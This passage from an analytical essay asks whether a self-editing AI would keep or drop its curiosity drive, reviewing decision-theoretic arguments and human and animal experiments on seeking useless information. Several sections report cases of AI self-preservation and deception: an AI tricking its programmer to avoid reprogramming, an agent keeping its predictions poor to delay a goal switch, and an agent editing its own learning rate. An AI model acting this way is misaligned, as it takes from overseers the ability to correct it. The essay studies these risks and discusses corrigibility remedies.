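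This is the closest thing to a formal result supporting the claim that an AI would replace its curiosity, but Everitt and colleagues present it as a problem. Even an agent that reasons perfectly from its beliefs may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Suppose the agent calculates the later benefit of plan A's novelty as 1 when it is really 4. Plan A is then worth 14, but the agent chooses B every time and never gets the experience that would correct its estimate. With the crude guess of 3, it would have chosen A and learned the real benefit. So an agent that drops a guess may lose a great deal even though it expects to lose nothing.

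*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses a more general form of this risk, which it calls the utility–learning tension. Changes that raise an agent's expected performance can damage its ability to learn, so later corrections have little effect. An agent that took this risk into account would value exploring more, and might keep some of its old habits to protect against its own mistakes.

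### Goals that welcome a change

An agent that judges by its current goals and correctly foresees the results can still accept a change if one of those goals favours the change. Suppose the agent also wants not to be easily distracted, and values this at 2. Removing its curiosity then leads to a total of 14, so the agent removes it. An agent that was proud of its curiosity would have an extra reason to keep it.

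Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, regards resistance to such changes as a very strong default, particularly in agents that care about the distant future. For example, a man campaigning for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it was. But people are often glad that their desires have changed with age, and believe they have grown wiser. Byrnes admits that they may just be making the best of changes they could not have prevented, but thinks the example shows that resistance is not inevitable.

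An agent can also benefit from changing its utility function when the change affects how other agents treat it. Omohundro allows that an agent might add a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter attackers. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually make such a change only if it expects to do better as judged by its old utility function, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

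Other people's or agents' reactions could give an agent a reason to drop curiosity or to adopt it. Suppose people fear that a curious AI will experiment on them, so there is an even chance that they will shut it down unless it visibly removes the drive. Keeping its curiosity is then worth 6.5 (half of 13), and removing it is worth 12. But in the earlier example of partners who share what their searches produce, a calculating agent would benefit from becoming curious if that won it a curious partner. Miller and colleagues expect an AI with no serious rivals to keep its goals, and one in extreme competition to give up nearly all of them.

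Omohundro mentions another exception, which is probably less important. An agent might delete part of its utility function to save storage if it expected never to use that part again. A curious agent could do this once it was sure it would never meet anything new.

### When a calculation would replace the drive

For an agent that judges by its current goals and foresees the results, the decision comes down to one comparison. It removes the drive if:

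g − c > n

Here g is what the agent expects to gain on its other goals by choosing without the drive, c is the value of the resources the calculation uses, and n is the value, by the agent's present goals, of the discoveries it would give up. In the first version of the example, g is 2 and n is 3, so the agent keeps its curiosity even if calculating uses no resources. In the second, g is 1 and n is 0, so the agent switches to calculating if c is less than 1.

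The argument that a capable AI would adopt the more efficient method is about g and c. As an agent becomes more capable, calculating takes less effort and its estimates improve, so it has more reason to drop a curiosity that was only a means. But greater capability, however great, does not by itself reduce n to zero. The claim that an AI would replace its drive with a calculation therefore follows if and only if the AI puts no value on discovery itself, or less than it would gain by switching.

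"Replacing the drive" can also mean replacing only the agent's method of seeking discoveries. An agent that wants discoveries may have only a crude urge to investigate whatever looks odd. By calculating where it would learn the most, it might find a plan C that yields 10 on the task and 5 units of novelty, for a score of 15. It would then drop the urge in favour of this method, but it would still want to discover things for their own sake.

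### An agent unsure what its curiosity is for

The comparison is harder if the agent can't tell whether its curiosity is an end or a means. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the 3 units are a terminal value and a 70 per cent chance that they stand for a later benefit worth 1. Plan A's expected value is then 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 11.6, so the agent should choose B if it has to choose now.

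The agent still need not remove its curiosity, because it can follow plan B today and leave the drive alone. If it can learn whether curiosity is an end before it chooses, it will take A when curiosity is an end and B otherwise, for an average of 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 12 = 12.3. Removing the drive first would fix the result at 12. Learning what its curiosity is for is therefore worth 0.3 to the agent, by an ordinary value-of-information calculation. This comparison assumes that the agent can measure both possibilities on the same scale.

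Omohundro expects agents to want to clarify goals that their makers left buried in complicated code. To test whether it values discovery for its own sake, the agent could ask whether it would give up anything for a discovery it was certain it could never use. But if agents form values partly by interpreting their own habits, as Ruthenis suggests, asking the question might determine the answer as well as reveal it. An agent that is unsure has a good reason to delay any change it could not reverse.

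### Values with no fixed exchange rate

An agent may also want both novelty and success at its task without having decided how much novelty is worth relative to success. Suppose plan A is better than plan B if a unit of novelty is worth more than two thirds of a unit of task success, and worse if it is worth less. If the agent values a unit of novelty at one unit of success when thinking about discovery, but at half a unit when thinking about the task, it will prefer plan A in the first case and plan B in the second.

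This agent can lose value by switching back and forth between plans. It starts with plan A. While thinking about the task, it rates A at 11.5 and B at 12, so it gives up 0.2 to switch. Later, while thinking about discovery, it gives up another 0.2 to switch back. It is now back on plan A but 0.4 worse off, and after five rounds it has lost 2. Omohundro compares agents like this to someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so keeps driving in circles. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives (2013)*, he argues that any irrationality gives a system an opportunity to improve itself, so the system will work to become more rational.

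Such an agent has a reason to fix an exchange rate, but the argument doesn't determine which rate. If it decides while thinking about the task, it may value each unit of novelty at half a unit on the task, which would weaken its curiosity without removing it. It would choose plan B over plan A, but would still prefer a plan with 11 on the task and 3 units of novelty, which scores 12.5. If it decides while thinking about discovery, it will keep its curiosity at full strength. It could also avoid the losses without fixing a rate, by remembering what it has given up and refusing any series of trades that would leave it worse off than when it started.

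### Further training

An agent can also lose its curiosity without deciding to. In the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, one learning process improves the agent's picture of the world while another adjusts its desires to fit the rewards it receives. The second process can remove desires as well as create them, as when people with depression stop wanting to do things they used to enjoy.

Suppose the agent's liking for plan A's novelty starts at 3, but the novelty leads to a reward of only 1. Each time the agent follows plan A, training moves the liking a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. After seven times, the liking has fallen to about 1.96, and plan B looks better. If the agent then stops choosing A, it gets no new experience that would lower the liking further. A drive can therefore survive in a weakened form because the agent no longer acts on it. If the trainers' reward includes a bonus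 for discovery itself, training can keep the liking strong.

An agent that understood this might protect its desires by avoiding certain experiences. Byrnes has never smoked, for fear of becoming addicted, and calls this sort of caution "deliberate incomplete exploration". An AI could also protect its desires by altering its own learning rate. A curious agent may find it hard to avoid the risky experiences, because it has never tried them.

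Neither continuing nor stopping the training is clearly safe. The longer training continues, the more closely an agent's desires match the reward, including any mistakes in the reward. An AI rewarded for positive feedback might learn to force people to give it. If training stops early, the agent's desires depend on the order of its experiences and may generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes offers no solution.

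### Switching the drive off

Designers could instead remove curiosity once it had served its purpose. Byrnes proposes giving an AI a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing and needs something to lead it to useful experiences, and thinks designers could probably turn the drive off later. By then, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, would have learned that looking for surprises helps.

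Byrnes wants to turn the drive off because it competes with concern for people. For example, an AI deciding whether to rescue someone from a fire should not be torn by curiosity about how people behave when they are burning. One critic worried that an AI without curiosity would overlook things, such as a nearby fire hose. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable AI would notice if it was paying too little attention to new information, and could correct this.

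The timing is difficult. If designers switch the drive off too early, the AI may not yet have learned to seek information as a means to other goals, and may stop improving. If they wait too long, it may already want discoveries for their own sake. Turning off the reward would not delete that desire, though further training might gradually weaken it. The AI would also have a reason to resist. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI, Byrnes describes an AI that wants to cure cancer and tricks its programmer into not reprogramming it, because a reprogrammed version would be less likely to find the cure. A curious AI that expected its designers to turn a future worth 13 into one worth 12 would have a similar motive.

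Hibbard describes a built-in version of the switch. The agent first follows a training utility function that makes it learn about its environment, then changes to its mature goals. It can decide when to change by checking how accurate its predictions have become. If an agent needs to keep learning, Hibbard suggests mixing the two functions or alternating between them. But a realistic agent that judged the whole future by the training function would want to delay the change, perhaps by keeping its predictions poor. Designers could avoid this by writing a single utility function that counts discoveries up to a fixed date and other results after it. The agent would then approve of the switch by its present values, as long as it could not move the date.

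*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers another way to reduce resistance, by constructing goals that accept updates. The agent evaluates its options as though its goal would persist even after an update arrived through an approved channel. In the two-plan example, it would count on 13 whether or not it allowed the update, so it would gain nothing by blocking it. The method removes an agent's instrumental reasons for protecting its goals, but it would not be enough for an agent that also wanted to remain curious as an end in itself.

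## Do people and animals stop wanting information they know is useless?

Humans are the only known minds that have a curiosity drive and can also reason about what information is worth. Experimenters can test whether reasoning is enough to make the drive go away by charging people for information they know they can't use. These experiments can't show what an agent would do if it could delete the drive, because people can't delete theirs. Experiments on animals show how strong the drive can be in minds that reason much less.

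### Exploring without a reward

Clark Hull's theory of motivation, one of the most influential in psychology, did not include curiosity as a separate drive. He held that all behaviour comes from bodily needs, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting those needs. If a sound regularly comes before food, for example, the sound becomes rewarding and an animal will work to hear it. On this theory, animals explore because exploring has led them to food or safety before.

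Singh and colleagues review the findings that turned most psychologists against this explanation. In 1950 Harry Harlow argued that rhesus monkeys must have a drive to handle things, because they would work on mechanical puzzles for hours without any reward. Other monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Under some conditions, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Experimenters could also use the chance to explore as a reward for teaching an animal something else.

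Two findings count against the idea that the animals learned to like exploring by associating it with food or another bodily reward. First, a learned reward fades once it is no longer paired with the original one. An animal that works to hear a sound associated with food eventually stops if food no longer follows, which psychologists call extinction. Yet the animals kept seeking chances to explore without any further pairing with a bodily reward. Second, children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to associate it with food or comfort.

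The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded that exploration was unlikely to be "a derivative of hunger, thirst, sexual appetite, pain, fear of pain" and the like. Everyone in this debate agreed that exploring helps animals survive, but they disagreed about whether each animal learns during its own life that exploring is useful or whether the motive to explore evolved. Singh and colleagues judge that most of the evidence favours evolution.

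Even if curiosity is innate rather than derived from hunger, bodily needs such as hunger can still affect it. Kamath, Lodder and Bilsel (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, found that hunger changes how animals explore a new object, and traced the change to dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning what to seek. Innate curiosity can also create learned rewards. Singh and colleagues point out that whatever regularly predicts a discovery can become attractive, just as a sound that regularly comes before food does.

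### Giving up water to know sooner

These early findings don't show that animals want information they cannot use, because a rat that crosses a grid into a new place might find food there. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether two macaque monkeys wanted such information. In each trial, a monkey looked at one of two coloured targets and a few seconds later received a large or a small drink of water. The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One target led to a shape that showed how large the drink would be, and the other led to a shape that didn't. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative target about 80 per cent of the time and the other nearly always.

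The monkeys might have used the warning to get their mouths ready and so enjoy the water more. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka therefore ran a second version in which the monkeys always found out well before the water came, and chose only whether to find out immediately or after a delay. Both monkeys preferred to know immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

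Those monkeys lost no water by choosing information, so their choices showed only a preference. But in *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015), monkeys "reliably sacrificed" water to learn early how a gamble had turned out. According to the University of Rochester, where some of the researchers worked, the monkeys chose the informative gamble even when its winnings were up to 25 per cent smaller.

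Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) report in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking* that mice, too, gave up water for information about a coming reward they could not change. The mice got this information from smells.

Nobody can explain to a monkey or a mouse that the information is useless. These animals may have been following a general tendency that works well outside the laboratory, where early warning of a reward often helps. Experimenters have to test people to find out whether knowing that information is useless removes the desire for it.

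### People who know they cannot use the answer

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, adapted the monkeys' task for 80 people in two experiments. Each round was a lottery with an even chance of winning 20 cents or nothing, and the researchers told everyone that the outcomes were already fixed. While they waited, people watched five cards turn over one at a time. They could choose cards whose majority colour showed whether they had won, or similar-looking cards that revealed nothing about the outcome. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted from the winnings only if the person won.

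In the first experiment, people chose the informative cards in 44 per cent of rounds and gave up 2.9 per cent of their available winnings to see them. Someone who cared only about money would have given up nothing, and someone who always chose the informative cards would have given up about 11 per cent. People chose these cards less often as the price rose, though some paid even 5 cents. So people weighed the price, but they still put some value on information they knew was useless.

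Their preference also stayed about the same through seven blocks of trials. If they had been paying because they misunderstood the lottery or hoped to learn how it worked, they should have paid less as they gained experience. But the trials lasted only an hour, and people had little reason to resist their curiosity, because giving up 2.9 per cent of their winnings meant losing only about 30 Australian cents.

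In a later experiment, reported in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* (2021), participants confirmed that they understood the information could not affect the lottery, then chose whether to make a greater effort to get it. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* (2023) notes that people have been willing to make such an effort, and finds that acute stress does not remove the preference for information they cannot use.

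*When knowledge hurts* (2023) tested whether people would accept a painful stimulus to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery immediately. They wanted the information less when the pain was stronger, but they accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They were also more willing when the lottery was worth more on average and when its two possible prizes were further apart. These factors shouldn't matter to someone who can't act on the answer, but they often would outside the laboratory, where it is more important to know about large differences than small ones.

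### Magic tricks and electric shocks

People are also curious about things that have nothing to do with a coming reward. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, showed 32 people short films of magic tricks and asked how much they wanted to know the secret. A wheel of fortune then showed the chance of losing a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six. Winning improved a person's chances of seeing the secret after the experiment, and losing made an electric shock more likely. In other trials the prize was food, and the participants had not eaten for at least two hours.

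People gambled less often when a shock was more likely. At the same odds, they gambled more often when they were more curious about the trick or hungrier for a particular food. Lau and colleagues repeated the experiment with 29 people, who also estimated their own chances of winning. Curiosity did not noticeably change these estimates, so they seem to have accepted the risk without misjudging it. In brain scans of another 61 people, accepting a gamble was associated with activity in much the same reward areas whether the prize was food or an answer.

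The researchers attached electrodes to everyone in these experiments, and most of the participants asked afterwards had expected a shock, but nobody received one. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), people could give themselves real shocks while they sat and thought. A large majority of those who did tried all four kinds, and many said afterwards that they had been curious, for instance about how two of the shocks differed. Some had other reasons, such as suspecting that the equipment did not work as the researchers had said.

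Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, studied people's desire to know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. They describe this desire as strong, even though the answer can make people regret their choice. But the answer may help with similar choices later, so this is weaker evidence about useless information than the fixed lotteries are.

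### Wanting the answer or wanting the feeling

Information that can't help a person win money may still make the wait more pleasant. Suppose that learning early about a win gives a person pleasure worth 3 cents, and learning early about a loss causes disappointment equivalent to losing 1 cent. With even odds, the information is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 cent. If the person pays 1 cent for it only after a win, it costs half a cent on average. An ordinary calculation that counts feelings as well as money therefore shows that the person should buy it.

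*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) develops an explanation of this kind, in which good news increases the pleasure of looking forward to a reward. Monkeys choosing between targets that gave information always, half the time or never preferred the ones that gave it more often, and the paper's model reproduces these choices. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also allow that the shape announcing a large drink may attract monkeys more than the shape announcing a small one repels them.

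Bennett and colleagues instead suggest that people dislike long periods of uncertainty. For 37 of the 40 people in their first experiment, a model with a penalty for uncertainty fitted their choices better than a model that counted only money. But they point out that a model with a bonus for information in place of the penalty would make exactly the same predictions, so the choices alone can't show whether people are escaping discomfort or seeking something they like.

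*Curiosity or savouring* (2021) reports four experiments with lotteries whose outcomes people could not influence. Their curiosity depended on how uncertain the outcome was and whether it would be a gain or a loss. A desire to reduce uncertainty would not alone explain the difference between gains and losses, and savouring (looking forward to good news) would not alone explain the separate effect of uncertainty. Savouring also poorly explains curiosity about the magic tricks, because learning the secret brings no later prize to look forward to.

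If people seek useless information to relieve suspense, a mind that felt no suspense would lack that reason to seek it. It might still want to understand things for their own sake, but the lottery experiments can't show that people do. The experiments with magic tricks come closer to showing this, although even there people may care more about the satisfaction of finding out than about the secret itself.

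### People also calculate

People who will pay for a useless answer can still be sensitive to how useful an answer is. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014), Wilson, Geana and colleagues had people choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. The first four choices were compulsory, and in some games they gave the player three results from one machine and one from the other. The player then had either one free choice or six. People tried the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices left than when they had one, as an agent that calculates the value of information would. They also chose more randomly with six choices left, which is a cruder way to explore.

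People seem to know why they do this. *Multifaceted confidence in exploratory choice*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, describes a version of the task in which a hundred people rated their confidence in their first free choice. When they chose an uncertain machine with a lower average so far, they were more confident that it would increase their total reward than that it would give a larger immediate reward. This suggests that they explored to gain more later.

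Wang, Gerken and colleagues, in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, compared people with rats. The rats chose between two feeders, each of which gave a fixed number of drops of sugar water, from 0 to 5, for the length of a game. In most games, a light first guided the rat to one feeder, so that it knew what that feeder gave, and the rat then had one or more free choices. The average number of drops an agent can expect depends on how many choices it has:

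| Drops from the known feeder | One choice: stay | One choice: try the other | Six choices: stay | Six choices: try the other, then use the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 18 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 24 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 30 | 27.5 |

An agent that calculates should therefore explore more with six choices than with one, since with six it would try the other feeder even if the known one gives 3 drops. But rats that played both games in the same session explored less with six. They also tried the unknown feeder more than a quarter of the time when the known one gave 5 drops, although no feeder could give more. In another version, every visit gave a random number of drops, so there was nothing to learn. The rats still chose the unfamiliar feeder on their first free choice more often than they switched feeders on later choices. Wang and colleagues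 suggest that its novelty may have attracted them, though habits from earlier versions may also have contributed.

Forty students played a similar game with slot machines that paid between 1 and 5 points. They tried the unknown machine 70.2 per cent of the time when they had two free choices, 71.7 per cent with five and 74.2 per cent with ten. A calculation like the one in the table gives 60, 60 and 80 per cent as the best rates for someone who wants only points. The students adjusted in the right direction, but not by enough, and they explored too much in the shorter games. Random mistakes don't explain the excess, because they would have pulled the rate down towards 50 per cent.

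Bennett and colleagues note that people often seek more information than is optimal in tasks like these, and suggest that people may value information for its own sake as well as for its usefulness. If so, people still have the drive for information, and reasoning adds to it and guides it. That would explain why they explore more when exploring is more useful but still explore somewhat too much when it isn't.

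Human curiosity also seems to follow what people can expect to learn. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, describe curiosity as an adaptation to a world where new situations keep arising. People often explore by forming hypotheses and then acting in ways likely to distinguish between them, and children do this in play. This is more selective than attraction to anything new, but it still concerns how much there is to learn. Lange and Kording list the intrinsic value of understanding among the properties of human goals, alongside the practical reasons for wanting it.

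### From people to other minds

The experiments give good evidence that curiosity can survive explicit reasoning about what information is for. People knew the lottery was fixed, and some had confirmed that they understood this, yet they still wanted the answer and gave something up for it.

The likely reason is that the reward system responds to information however useful a person has judged it to be. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 nerve cells in their monkeys, which they took to be dopamine cells, and found that the cells that signalled a larger drink than expected typically also signalled the prospect of information. The response to information was stronger in the monkey that preferred it more strongly. If the human brain works in much the same way, deciding that an answer is not worth 5 cents does not switch off the signal that makes the answer attractive.

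This makes people a poor guide to agents that can edit themselves. The experiments can't distinguish a drive people would choose to keep from one they can't remove. An agent with access to its own code could either overrule the drive or remove it, and whether it would remove it depends on what it values.

People are an even less direct guide to agents that have only learned to explore, because the curiosity in these experiments probably has an innate basis, as the animal studies suggest. By contrast, an animal that has learned to associate a sound with food loses its attraction to the sound once it no longer predicts food. This extinction is some evidence that a learned taste for information would fade once the information stopped being useful, if the agent kept learning. None of these experiments gave people a new interest, made it useless and then measured how long it lasted. It is also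 unclear whether a trained AI's tendencies are more like innate drives or learned ones.

Evolution may have kept human curiosity partly because it helps people remember what they learn. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* (2024) reviews evidence that people remember an answer better when they were curious about it, and that they also better remember unrelated information they come across while curious. A person who calculated perfectly which facts to look up, but felt no curiosity about them, might therefore remember fewer of them. A machine that stores everything it reads would not need curiosity for this purpose.

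Bennett and colleagues suggest that valuing information for its own sake may help people, as a curiosity drive can help other limited agents, because the usefulness of information is often too hard to calculate. But people still value information even in a simple lottery where they can work out that it is useless.

### Wanting to be curious

People also approve of their curiosity, as Yudkowsky and Soares observe, which is different from feeling it. Lau, Ozono and colleagues quote Einstein's remark that he had no special talent except being passionately curious. They also recall Orpheus, who lost Eurydice for good because he could not resist looking back at her. A person may admire curiosity in Einstein's case and still wish Orpheus had been less curious.

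How curious a person is can differ from how curious they want to be. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the repeated checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder may be a form of excessive information seeking. A person who keeps checking whether the door is locked may badly want to know and also wish the urge would stop. Someone bored by a subject may wish they were more curious about it.

The experimenters never asked participants whether they were glad to want the information. Someone who paid to see the cards might happily give up that desire during the experiment but refuse to lose their curiosity about everything else. An agent that could edit itself would be choosing which desires to keep, so whether it approved of a desire would matter more than how strong the desire was.
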